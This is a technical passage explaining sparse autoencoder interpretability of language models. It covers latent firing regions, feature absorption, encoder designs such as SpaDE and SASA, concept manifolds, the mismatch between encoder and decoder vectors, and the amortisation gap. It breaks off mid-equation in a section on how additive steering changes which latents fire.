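They repeated the measurement on embeddings (vectors that represent whole inputs or parts of them) of photographs from ten classes in the Imagenette dataset and of sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. In one ReLU SAE, five latents raised the F1 for tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star sentences, three latents raised the F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590. Each extra latent removes some false positives but can also remove part of the concept, so the F1 eventually stops rising.

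Among ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 classes got their best score from a group of latents. But with TopK SAEs included, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single TopK latent. This fits the geometry, because even a single TopK latent's region has many boundaries, set by the other latents' pre-activations.

The image embeddings had better boundaries than the ones the SAEs found. A linear classifier reached an F1 of about 0.998 on Imagenette, while the best groups of latents reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU. The classifier had the advantage of training on the labels, and its score was measured on its training data. Still, there are flat boundaries that nearly separate the classes, and SAE training has no term that rewards finding them.

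A group of latents can also detect a concept that was absent from training. When tench images were left out of training, the best group of ReLU latents still identified tench with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. Almost all the images in the region where these latents all fired were tench, but many tench images fell outside it.

### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

Zhang and colleagues then tested a language model, Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 alphabetic tokens from its vocabulary and 36 ReLU and TopK SAEs. The concepts were the 26 possible first letters of a token. A linear probe identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so a linear method could readily recover this information.

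One test measured how often an SAE has a latent that picks out the tokens starting with a given letter. For each pair of SAE and letter, the test used the latent that fires on the fewest tokens overall, among those that fire on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The pair passed if at least 70% of the tokens that latent fires on start with the letter. Only 5% of the 936 pairs passed, 9% for TopK SAEs and 2% for ReLU SAEs. Choosing the latent with the highest F1 instead also gave 5%.

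In 55% of pairs, the latent fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but its total was 2.7 times the number of tokens the letter has. The extra tokens often had the letter in second place or a little later. For example, the latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". "The letter near the start" describes such a latent better, but still only roughly.

Common ways of testing labels can hide this mismatch. A rule that a language model wrote for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens sampled in fixed numbers from each group. On the whole vocabulary, where far more tokens fall outside the concept, the rule's F1 was 0.55.

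### Absorption: a specific case outside the general region

Latents for a general concept can also fail to fire on specific examples of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A second latent, which fires on variants of "short", supplies the missing information. The researchers call this feature absorption.

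Sparsity encourages it. Suppose a model represents "starts with s" as a unit vector p and "short" as a perpendicular unit vector q. Most "s" words give the activation p, while "short" gives p + q. The readable solution has one latent for p and another for q, and both fire on "short", each at strength 1. The alternative is:

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Strength on p | Strength on p + q |
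|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | p − q | p | 1 | 0 |
| Specific | √2 q | (p + q)/√2 | 0 | √2 |

Both solutions reconstruct the two activations perfectly. On "short", the alternative uses one latent instead of two, with an L1 penalty of √2 instead of 2. The general latent's firing region is still a halfspace, but its boundary has tilted so that "short" lies just outside. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the boundary can tilt away from many specific words at once, because the encoder vector can subtract a different direction for each.

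Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the decoder vector of the specific feature's latent became a mixture of both features.

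The "short" example comes from a real SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with s" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter, and this effect disappeared when the component along the probe direction was removed first. The general latent had an F1 of 0.81. A reader looking only at its strongest examples would not notice the gap.

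In TopK SAEs, rank interference can cause absorption without a tilted boundary. Zhang and colleagues found that, with k = 20, the general latent's pre-activation was positive on 85–96% of tokens where only a specific latent fired. With k of 80 or more, the general latent's median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900, far from the cut-off.

The specific concept also may not lie inside the general one. The "s" latent in the earlier example missed 682 tokens, and a single other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic", and only 56% of its tokens start with "s". Among 7,067 absorbing latents across the SAEs, about half the tokens did not start with the letter concerned. In these cases, absorption happens where the two latents' regions would overlap, and the SAE uses only one of them there.

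Letting more latents fire reduces absorption but makes the regions broader. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the general latent fired in 41% of the cases where a specific one did at k = 40, 91% at k = 160, and 99% at k = 640. But at k = 640, the general latent for one letter fired on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters.

### The geometry that each encoder assumes

Different encoders produce different region shapes, so they suit different arrangements of concepts. Hindupur and colleagues argue that every SAE architecture therefore builds in an assumption about the data. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the assumption is that a flat boundary separates each concept from the others. For TopK, it is that concepts occupy different ranges of angles and that each needs the same number of latents.

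An experiment with six clusters in a plane tested the assumption about flat boundaries. The cluster centres were 60 degrees apart around the origin, and their distances from it alternated between 1 and 3. The three outer clusters form a triangle that contains the inner ones, so by the first theorem no ReLU latent can isolate an inner cluster.

ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one, which is the score of a halfspace that contains the inner cluster and two others. A better-placed halfspace could contain the inner cluster and only one outer cluster, for an F1 of about 0.67, so the low score is due partly to the geometry and partly to the training. TopK latents scored about equally on inner and outer clusters, but not very well on either.

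A second experiment tested how many latents SAEs use for each concept. The data had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. BatchTopK, which Hindupur and colleagues did not test here, also lets the number of latents vary.

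### SpaDE: an encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to handle both cases. Each latent has a prototype w_i, a point in activation space, and its score for an activation x is −κ‖x − w_i‖², where κ is a scale. The sparsemax function turns these scores into firing strengths by subtracting a common cutoff and setting negative results to zero, with the cutoff chosen so that the strengths sum to 1. A latent therefore fires when its prototype is close enough to the activation relative to the other prototypes.

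For example, suppose three prototypes lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with κ = 1. At x = 0.3, the first two latents fire at strengths 0.7 and 0.3. The middle latent fires only between 0 and 2, so it can isolate a concept in the middle, which no single halfspace could do. The outer latents' regions extend without limit, because the strengths sum to 1 and so at least one latent must fire at every point.

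SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, and it adapted the number of latents to each cluster's dimension. It got the same score for parts of speech in two-layer transformers trained on an artificial grammar, and for four Imagenette classes in a vision model. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is the best SAE for every purpose. It can split a concept into overly specific latents, and in all their tests only one of the concepts was present at a time.

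That last limitation matters for language models, whose activations contain many concepts at once. In the earlier example, each activation is a sum of 50 perpendicular vectors, one per concept. If each vector has length one, the squared distance between two activations is 100 when they have no concept in common and 98 when they share one. Sharing a concept barely changes the distance, so a halfspace is the better detector here.

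### From small clusters to language models

The two-dimensional experiments may exaggerate how often concepts surround one another. In a plane, a straight line can divide three points in general position in every possible way, but not four. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a hyperplane can do this for 2,305 such points. Concepts that a line cannot separate in a plane may therefore be easy to separate in a language model.

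The results on real embeddings support this objection. A linear classifier separated the Imagenette classes almost perfectly, and a linear probe identified most first letters. Good flat boundaries therefore existed in those cases, and the SAE latents failed because training produced different ones. The theorems set an upper limit on what halfspaces can do, and real latents may fall well below it for reasons the small clusters don't illustrate.

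This also affects how to read the tests of Hindupur and colleagues on trained networks. They take the lower F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU latents on some parts of speech as a sign that those parts of speech are harder to separate linearly. Poor training could also lower the scores, and telling the two explanations apart would require comparison with a linear classifier on the same activations. The Gemma study used isolated tokens and spelling, so it provides little evidence about concepts that depend on a longer text.

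### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts in language models have shapes that are hard to capture with a single latent, such as the circle of weekdays. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) found such curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, for ages, temperatures, colours and years in Llama-3.1-8B. Gradually moving an activation from the Wednesday average towards the Thursday average changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model uses this structure.

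A halfspace that cuts a circle contains one arc of it. Several latents can cover the whole circle in two main ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call compact capture, a few latents act as coordinates. For example, four ReLU latents with encoder and decoder vectors pointing right, left, up and down reconstruct a circle around the origin exactly. Each fires on half the circle, at most two fire at any point, and none corresponds to a particular day.

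The alternative is tiling, in which each latent covers a small part of the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents tiling an artificial circle. If only one latent fires at a time, N evenly spaced latents leave an error of up to sin(π/N) on a circle of radius 1. This is 0.71 for 4 latents, 0.38 for 8 and 0.13 for 24. Because more latents keep lowering the error, an SAE may use them to tile the circle instead of to represent rarer concepts.

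Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalise this calculation. Suppose a concept varies in all directions within a d-dimensional subspace, and at most k latents can fire for it at once. If k is smaller than d, reconstructing activations of length t to within a small error ε takes at least

C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

decoder vectors, where the constant C does not depend on ε. For d = 6 and k = 1, halving the error multiplies this number by 32. For k = 2, it multiplies it by 4. Once k reaches 6, six decoder vectors are enough for any accuracy, provided that their coefficients can be negative.

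The L1 penalty favors adding latents even when a compact solution is possible. For a point on the unit circle at 45 degrees, the "right" and "up" latents each fire at 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41. An extra latent pointing at 45 degrees would fire alone at strength 1, for a penalty of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any such in-between direction lowers the best achievable loss under the L1 penalty, but their proof doesn't cover TopK.

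Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B to see which solution occurs in practice. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs had not found a compact solution. They found that the latents covered partly overlapping regions of different sizes rather than dividing the manifolds into separate pieces, which they call dilution. On the manifold of years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others responded to the decade.

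Each such latent can have a sensible label that describes only part of the concept. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the Llama study, gives the example of temperature in its summary *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. To find which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures on colours, days and temperatures. Statistics of which latents fire together recovered the groups, but cosine similarity between decoder vectors did not.

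The circle also shows why one latent may be unable to detect "any day of the week". If activations without a weekday lie at the centre of the circle, the convex hull of the weekday activations contains them. By the second theorem, no group of ReLU latents that must all fire together can then separate the two sets. A set of tiles can still cover the circle if any one tile firing counts as detection. If all weekday activations share a component that other activations lack, the circle is displaced from the rest and a single halfspace can pick it out.

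Dalili and Mahdavi change the encoder so that one unit can cover such a shape. Their SASA (Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder) arranges latents in groups, each with its own small encoder matrix E_g, and keeps the groups with the largest length ‖E_g x‖. If SASA used a fixed threshold instead of a ranking, a group would fire everywhere outside a cylinder. That region is not convex, so it can contain a whole circle without containing the circle's centre.

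On GPT-2 small, SASA was compared with SAEs that had the same number of decoder vectors. Full absorption on first letters, where all of a letter's main latents are nearly or completely silent, occurred at a rate of 8.7% in SASA and 21.4% in the best of the other SAEs. A classifier using one SASA group identified which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, with 86.2% accuracy, while one using up to six ordinary latents reached at most 68.9%. SASA reconstructed the activations slightly less well, and written descriptions predicted its groups' firing with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 86.3–88.4% for the other SAEs' latents. A group that covers every month and weekday is harder to describe in a sentence than a latent that fires on one of them.

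## Why the encoder and decoder vectors of one latent differ

The encoder vector of a latent is used to measure an activation x, and the decoder vector is used to change it. Both have as many coordinates as x, but they point in different directions because an SAE has far more latents than x has coordinates. Its decoder vectors therefore overlap, and the best vector for detecting a feature differs from the one that represents it. If the decoder vectors were all at right angles to one another, each encoder vector could point the same way as its decoder vector without making detection worse.

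### An example with two overlapping vectors

Suppose activations in a plane are sums x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2, where d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and the strengths f_1 and f_2 are zero or positive. Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. The encoder has to recover f_1 and f_2 from x.

Using d_1 to detect feature 1 doesn't work, because d_1·x = f_1 + 0.6 f_2. At x = 3d_2 = (1.8, 2.4), feature 1 is absent, but d_1·x = 1.8. A threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough for the latent to fire at x = d_1, where d_1·x = 1, also lets it fire at x = 3d_2.

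An exact reader w_1 must have dot product 1 with d_1 and 0 with d_2. If w_1 = (a, b), these conditions are a = 1 and 0.6a + 0.8b = 0, so w_1 = (1, −0.75). The same steps give w_2 = (0, 1.25).

| Activation | True strengths | Scores with d_1 and d_2 | Scores with w_1 and w_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d_1 = (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0 |
| 3d_2 = (1.8, 2.4) | 0, 3 | 1.8, 3 | 0, 3 |
| 2d_1 + 3d_2 = (3.8, 2.4) | 2, 3 | 3.8, 4.2 | 2, 3 |

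The cosine between w_1 and d_1 is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the angle between them is 37 degrees. With no bias, latent 1's boundary is perpendicular to w_1 and so runs along d_2. Adding any amount of d_2 moves the activation parallel to the boundary, so latent 1's score doesn't change.

We can also get w_1 by subtracting from d_1 its component along d_2, which leaves (0.64, −0.48), and dividing the result by 0.64. The more the two decoder vectors overlap, the larger the component we subtract. If their cosine is c, each w_i has a cosine of √(1 − c²) with its own decoder vector d_i, which is 0.8 for c = 0.6 but only 0.44 for c = 0.9.

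Exact readers amplify noise. Random noise in x affects a score in proportion to the reader's length, which is 1.25 here and would be 2.3 for c = 0.9. If the strengths vary independently and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the linear reader with the smallest squared error is proportional to Σ⁻¹d_1. This reader points along w_1 when there is little noise and turns almost all the way to d_1 as the noise grows. If the noise in each coordinate has the same variance as the strengths, the best reader is proportional to (1, −0.29), whose cosine with d_1 is 0.96. How far a reader should turn away from its decoder vector therefore depends on how much the overlapping features vary in the data.

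With 64,000 latents and 4,096 coordinates, an encoder vector w_i generally can't respond only to its own feature, because it would have to be perpendicular to the other 63,999 decoder vectors, which span the whole space. Training determines which other features each encoder vector ignores and which still affect it. In absorption, for example, a general latent's encoder vector subtracts the direction of a specific word.

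### Whether the best probe is the best steering vector

Interpretability researchers have disagreed about whether the best vector for detecting a feature is also the best one for steering. One argument that they are the same is that if a model represents a feature as the unit vector v, no other unit vector has a larger dot product with v. The argument that they differ is that the vectors used to read a set of features form the inverse of the matrix of vectors used to write them, and this inverse equals the matrix's transpose only if the writing vectors are perpendicular and have length one.

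In the two-vector example, a detector also has to ignore other features, which the argument for "yes" leaves out. No unit vector responds more strongly to feature 1 than d_1, but d_1 also picks up 0.6 for every unit of feature 2. The right vector to add for changing feature 1 alone is d_1. Adding w_1 instead would raise f_1 by 1.56 and lower f_2 by 0.94.

This answer assumes that "the feature" means the vector that the model writes. It could instead mean the vector that later layers use to read the activation. If those layers read two features by projecting onto v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the best probe for feature 1 is v_1 by definition, and the vector that raises this reading by 1 without changing the other is (1, −0.75). These are the same two vectors as before with their roles exchanged, so people who agree on the mathematics can give opposite answers. An SAE's equations remove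 this ambiguity for its latents, because w_i reads and d_i writes, but its reconstruction loss doesn't depend on which vectors the language model's later layers read.

The same distinction explains why two common ways of finding a concept's vector give different results. One method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. If feature 2 is equally strong in both groups, its contributions cancel, and the difference points along d_1, the direction the model adds to represent the concept. The other method trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. If feature 2 varies widely, the best boundary is parallel to d_2, so the classifier's weight vector points along w_1, which detects the concept better than d_1 does.

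### Predicting and controlling in trained models

Wattenberg and Viégas, in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. They cite several earlier reports of this and don't find it shocking in itself, since a linear probe can pick up spurious or redundant correlations. In the two-vector example, overlap between the written vectors is enough to produce the discrepancy, without any correlation between the features.

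They also suggest a cause that the example leaves out, feature multiplicity. A model may have several features for what people consider a single concept, such as toxicity. A probe trained on the last token of a prompt, which may be a harmless function word, can learn a different vector from the one that marks toxic words. In that case, finding a steering vector would require experiments to find the right combination of an SAE's decoder vectors, rather than just picking one from the list.

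A concept can be detectable in a model's activations but hard to steer, or the reverse. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts that are present in the activations of Gemma and OLMo models but not aligned with the models' output. Steering had no effect on them except at late layers. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which a steering vector controlled when a 70-billion-parameter model called external tools. The model's activations at those steps were nearly perpendicular to the vector, which made them hard to distinguish from activations at ordinary reasoning steps. The paper's tentative explanation is that the prompt format concentrates the decision into a single token, so steering at that token can be enough even without a consistent direction for the concept. The SAE equations cannot explain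 either case, because both depend on what the rest of the model does with the edited activation.

### Why the decoder still depends on the encoder

Although the encoder and decoder vectors do different jobs, training doesn't choose them independently. Budd and colleagues point out that, for a fixed encoder, finding the best decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem. The firing strengths are then known numbers, and the decoder has to predict x from them linearly. Setting the derivative of the squared error with respect to d_i to zero gives

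Σ f_i(x) (x − x̂) = 0

where the sum runs over the training activations. Let x̂_{−i} be the reconstruction without latent i's contribution, so that x̂ = x̂_{−i} + f_i(x) d_i. Solving for d_i gives

d_i = Σ f_i(x) (x − x̂_{−i}) / Σ f_i(x)²

The numerator adds up whatever the other latents leave unexplained, weighted by how strongly latent i fires. Activations outside the firing region contribute nothing to it, and strong firings count most. The encoder decides where a latent fires, and d_i then summarises what is missing from the reconstruction there. (If the designers fix the length of d_i at one, the first equation still holds in every direction perpendicular to d_i.)

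Budd and colleagues base a training method on this, alternating between improving the encoder by gradient descent and solving for the decoder exactly. With little training data, the method outperformed ordinary gradient descent on images of handwritten digits and on Gemma 2 2B.

Least squares alone doesn't determine which vectors should read and which should write. Suppose that, in the two-vector example, the encoder used d_1 and d_2 as its readers. At 3d_2 the firing strengths would be 1.8 and 3. The least-squares decoder for these strengths consists of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which are the exact readers from before, and it reconstructs the activation perfectly:

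1.8 × (1, −0.75) + 3 × (0, 1.25) = (1.8, 2.4)

The only disadvantage is that two latents fire instead of one. The sparsity penalty favours d_1 and d_2 as decoder vectors because an activation containing a single feature lies along one of them.

Reading features doesn't require a decoder. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trains an encoder whose units compete to account for each input, with no reconstruction loss. A classifier reached 93.4% accuracy using this encoder's outputs and 90.3% using a standard SAE's, though there were few trials. The encoder's units have firing regions but no vectors to steer with. One could fit vectors afterwards by least squares, but they would describe the data in each unit's region without having helped shape that region.

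### The alignment score

The simplest measure of how well a latent's encoder and decoder vectors match is their dot product, w_i·d_i, which Brzozowski and Chung (2026) call the alignment score in *Aligned Training*. They prefer it to the cosine because doubling the encoder vector and halving the decoder vector changes neither the score nor the reconstruction.

If a single latent without a bias has to reconstruct an activation s d_i on its own, it fires at strength s(w_i·d_i) and returns s(w_i·d_i) d_i. This is correct only if the alignment score is 1. Both latents in the two-vector example have a score of exactly 1, even though their cosines are 0.8. For a decoder vector of length one, any encoder vector of the form

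w_i = d_i + (a vector perpendicular to d_i)

has a score of 1. The perpendicular part is (0, −0.75) for latent 1. It has no effect on how the latent responds to d_i, but it changes how the latent responds to everything else. With a score of 1 and ‖d_i‖ = 1, the cosine is 1/‖w_i‖, so a low cosine means that the encoder vector is mostly perpendicular.

In SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, Brzozowski and Chung found two groups of latents, one with scores near 1 and the other with scores near zero. They conjecture that latents with zero or negative scores are uninterpretable artefacts of training, but the evidence is only suggestive. In SAEs on a small Pythia model, the score correlated at 0.65 with whether the latent also appeared in a second SAE, but at only 0.32 with how well a written description predicted its firing.

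Their experiments also show that the perpendicular part is useful. Weight tying, an older design, forces each encoder vector to equal its decoder vector. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, it reduced the number of latents that never fire but made the reconstructions worse. Aligned training fixes only the score at 1. It takes an unconstrained vector A_i and sets

w_i = A_i + ((1 − A_i·d_i) / ‖d_i‖²) d_i

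which adjusts the part along d_i and leaves the perpendicular part free. This also reduced dead latents to near zero, from about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, while improving the reconstructions. Separately trained SAEs also became more alike.

### Cosines in published SAEs

Liu and Deng measured the cosine between the encoder and decoder vectors of each latent in two public collections of SAEs. In Gemma Scope, on Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama Scope, on Llama-3.1-8B, it was much lower at every depth. The two collections differ in both their training and the underlying model, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference lowers the cosine.

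A cosine of 0.8 is far above chance, but 36% of the encoder vector's squared length is still perpendicular to the decoder vector. At a cosine of 0.55, 70% is perpendicular. These percentages are a poor guide to how many activations the perpendicular part affects, because even a small perpendicular part can have a large effect if the data vary strongly along it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give another reason, based on the large component that all of a model's activations share. They find that encoder vectors are almost perpendicular to the average activation, and argue that a latent whose encoder vector lay within, say, 40 degrees of it would fire on nearly every token. A sufficiently negative bias could prevent this if the shared component were constant, but a fixed bias can't cancel a component that varies in size between tokens, so in that case a perpendicular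 encoder vector is the better solution. This reason doesn't apply to the decoder vector, because it doesn't determine when the latent fires.

Zhang and Wang call the mismatch "natural and benign", because they hold that the decoder vector alone specifies the concept. The mismatch is benign for reconstruction, but it is less clear whether it is benign for labels, since most labels are based on where a latent fires. Zhang and Wang also describe "feature sharding", in which two latents have similar decoder vectors but fire in different contexts. One such pair is in a TopK SAE for Pythia 160M, where one latent fires in contexts with "the" and the other in possessive contexts, such as those with "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have a cosine of only 0.21. In the test data, the latents fired 316 and 57 times, and only 7 times together.

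Zhang and Wang added each decoder vector, scaled to the same length, at positions where neither latent was firing. Both additions raised the model's score for the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the overall changes in the output had a cosine of 0.94. Someone who read only the labels would expect different effects. This is a single hand-picked pair, but in a broader survey of pairs with similar decoder vectors, the two latents fired at largely separate positions in 21.5% of pairs.

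The training objective helps to explain why SAEs keep pairs of latents with similar decoder vectors but different encoder vectors. Merging such a pair would not reduce the number of active latents, because only one of the two needs to fire at a time. If two latents instead have nearly the same encoder vector, they fire together, and the SAE can replace them with one latent that writes d_i + d_j, which gives the same reconstruction with fewer active latents.

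### Reading the two vectors separately

Liu and Deng's main study interprets the encoder vector w_i and decoder vector d_i of each latent without using any text. The language model's embedding has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot products of w_i with these vectors estimate which input tokens switch latent i on. The unembedding is a second set of vectors, whose dot products with the model's final activation give each possible next token a score, called a logit. The dot products of d_i with the unembedding vectors, after the model's final normalisation, estimate which output tokens the latent promotes. For one latent in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, these include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

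Liu and Deng used three tests to count the latents with a clear token meaning on the encoder or decoder side. The top ten tokens had to have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of the top hundred had to be concentrated on a few tokens. They set the cut-offs at the median of one reference layer, so the absolute percentages depend on that choice, but the pattern across layers was fairly stable when they varied the cut-offs. They also used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to label whether the top five tokens shared a meaning, and its labels matched the test results on about 90% of latents or more.

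On Gemma-2-9B, about 25% of latents passed on each side, mostly in early and late layers. Gemma uses the same vectors for its embedding and unembedding, so the two sides can differ only as far as w_i and d_i differ. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate vectors, and its two sides diverged. On the encoder side, many latents passed in the first layers and almost none after the first third of the model. On the decoder side, the share that passed started near zero and rose to over 50% in the last layer. Early Llama latents can therefore respond to particular input tokens without promoting any recognisable output tokens, and late ones can do the reverse.

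A decoder vector can also have effects that a list of tokens doesn't capture. Attention heads move information between token positions by comparing a query from one position with keys from others. Liu and Deng projected the decoder vectors onto the queries and keys of the next layer. By their criteria, 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B would direct nearly all of some head's attention to ten or fewer other latents. These figures come from a simulation in which all latents compete with one another, but only a few are active at once in real text.

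Liu and Deng then used ablation to test the predictions about the decoder. They took up to 100 latents per layer that had passed the token tests, ablated each one in the text where it fires most strongly, and measured the change in the logit of its top predicted token. For comparison, they ablated a second latent that fired at the same position, had failed the token tests, and had a decoder vector of similar length. In 16 sets of comparisons, the latent that had passed had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The median change per set ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the latents that had passed and from 0.02 to 0.13 for those that had failed.

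Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design. Ablating a latent removes f_i(x) d_i, but the latents were matched on the length of d_i and not on the firing strength f_i(x). Each tested latent was at its peak, while its partner only had to be active, so ablation may have removed much smaller contributions from the partners. The results still confirm that the decoder projection identifies tokens on which a latent has a real effect, but the ratio between the two groups is probably too large.

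A similar test supported the attention predictions. In 93–100% of pairs, ablating the latent that the method had flagged as directing attention changed the relevant head's attention more than ablating the other latent did.

None of these ablations tests the encoder. Setting a latent to zero removes what its decoder vector adds, whereas the encoder projection predicts which inputs make the latent fire. Liu and Deng acknowledge this and rely on a language model judge for the encoder side. But the judge was given only lists of tokens, so its agreement confirms that the lists are coherent, but not that the tokens activate the latents. Running the tokens through the model and its sparse autoencoder and recording how strongly the latents fire would test this directly.

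### Whether the flat boundary is an artefact

Everything so far takes the SAE's encoder as given, and one can object that it is only a shortcut. In sparse coding, the older method from which SAEs descend, no encoder exists. For each activation, an algorithm searches for the strengths that minimise

‖x − Σ f_j d_j‖² + λ Σ f_j

with the decoder vectors held fixed. An SAE replaces this search with a single formula that it learns once and applies to every activation, which statisticians call amortised inference. The difference between the formula's result and the best achievable one is the amortisation gap. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) puts it, the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and training has found its best setting. If a latent's flat boundary belongs to the shortcut, it may reveal little about where the feature is present.

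O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the gap can't be zero when there are more features than coordinates and at least two can occur together. The proof extends the conditions from the two-vector example. Suppose a ReLU encoder without biases recovered every strength correctly:

1. On a d_i alone, latent i must fire at strength a, so w_i·d_i = 1.
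2. On a d_i + b d_j, latent i must still fire at strength a. Since its score is a + b(w_i·d_j), the product w_i·d_j must be zero.
3. This holds for every pair, so every encoder vector is perpendicular to all the other decoder vectors. The table of all products w_i·d_j then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
4. For N features, such a table has rank N. But its entries are dot products of vectors with only M coordinates, so its rank can be at most M, which is smaller than N.

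The theorem rules out an encoder that recovers every possible combination exactly, but it allows for one that is nearly right on almost all the combinations that occur. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier results guarantee recovery with high probability if the strengths are random and the encoder starts close enough to the right solution.

With a third vector in the plane, a single flat boundary can't always separate one direction from the others. Let d_3 = (−0.6, 0.8), and suppose every activation is a positive multiple of d_1, d_2 or d_3. Since d_2 = 1.2d_1 + d_3, any encoder vector w satisfies w·d_2 = 1.2(w·d_1) + w·d_3. If a latent fires on all large multiples of d_2, then w·d_2 is positive, so w·d_1 or w·d_3 must be positive too. The latent then also fires on large multiples of that vector, whatever its bias or threshold. Sparse coding still represents d_2 with latent 2 alone, because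 that has a penalty of 1, while using latents 1 and 3 would have a penalty of 2.2.

A TopK encoder with k = 1 also solves this case if it uses the decoder vectors as its encoder vectors. Each unit vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other unit vector, so the correct latent always ranks first. This is the argument for using the same vector to detect and to steer, and it is valid when latents are ranked against each other and only one feature is present at a time. O'Neill and colleagues did not test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

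Firing regions would still have flat boundaries under better inference. In sparse coding, the best strengths for a given set of active latents are an affine function of x, and linear inequalities determine where that set is the right one. Each latent's firing region is therefore a union of convex polyhedra, as it is under TopK. In the original two-vector example with a very small λ, latent 1 fires on a wedge of 143 degrees, while with the exact reader it fires on a half-plane. The two regions differ only on activations that no combination of positive strengths can produce. The simple encoder can therefore be the reason a firing region has only one flat face instead of several.

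O'Neill and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial activations with 8 coordinates, generated from 16 features with 3 active at a time. They compared an SAE encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an encoder with an extra layer. When both were trained directly on the true feature strengths, the correlation between estimated and true strengths was about 0.1 higher for the largest MLP than for the SAE encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods also had to learn the decoder, the MLP's advantage in estimating strengths nearly vanished, but sparse coding was still more than 10% better than the SAE.

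O'Neill and colleagues also trained all three methods on GPT-2 small, with 16,896 latents each. The MLP version had a reconstruction error of 5.5%, compared with 6.1% for the SAE, and used slightly fewer latents per token. Written descriptions were much better at predicting when its latents fired, with a median F1 of 0.83 against about 0.6. This is evidence against the worry that a more complex encoder produces less readable latents, though they say the size of the difference still needs an explanation. Sparse coding did no better than the SAE on this measure, so more thorough inference does not reliably make latents easier to describe. They attribute sparse coding's result to poor optimisation at this scale. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) lists as an open problem which sparse coding algorithms could handle tens of millions of features.

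There is also a case for keeping the encoder simple. The language model's own components begin by taking dot products with the activation, so the model may not use a feature that only an elaborate search can recover. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because activations are themselves the product of many layers of computation. The disagreement is partly about whether an SAE should find what the next layer can easily read, which favors a simple encoder, or everything the activation contains, some of which a simple encoder will miss.

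One method in their study keeps an SAE's decoder and replaces the encoder with a search at inference time. The same latent then fires on a different set of activations, so its label may change, but adding d_i to steer the model has the same effect.

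## What adding a decoder vector does to a latent's firing

Additive steering moves the activation from x to x + αd_i. We can run the SAE's encoder on the edited activation to calculate which latents fire, without running the rest of the language model. We can then find the smallest α that makes the steered latent fire, and see which other latents switch on or off as α increases.

### The crossing coefficient

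On the edited activation, latent i has the pre-activation

w_i·(x + α d_i) + b_i = u_i(x) + α (w_i·d_i)

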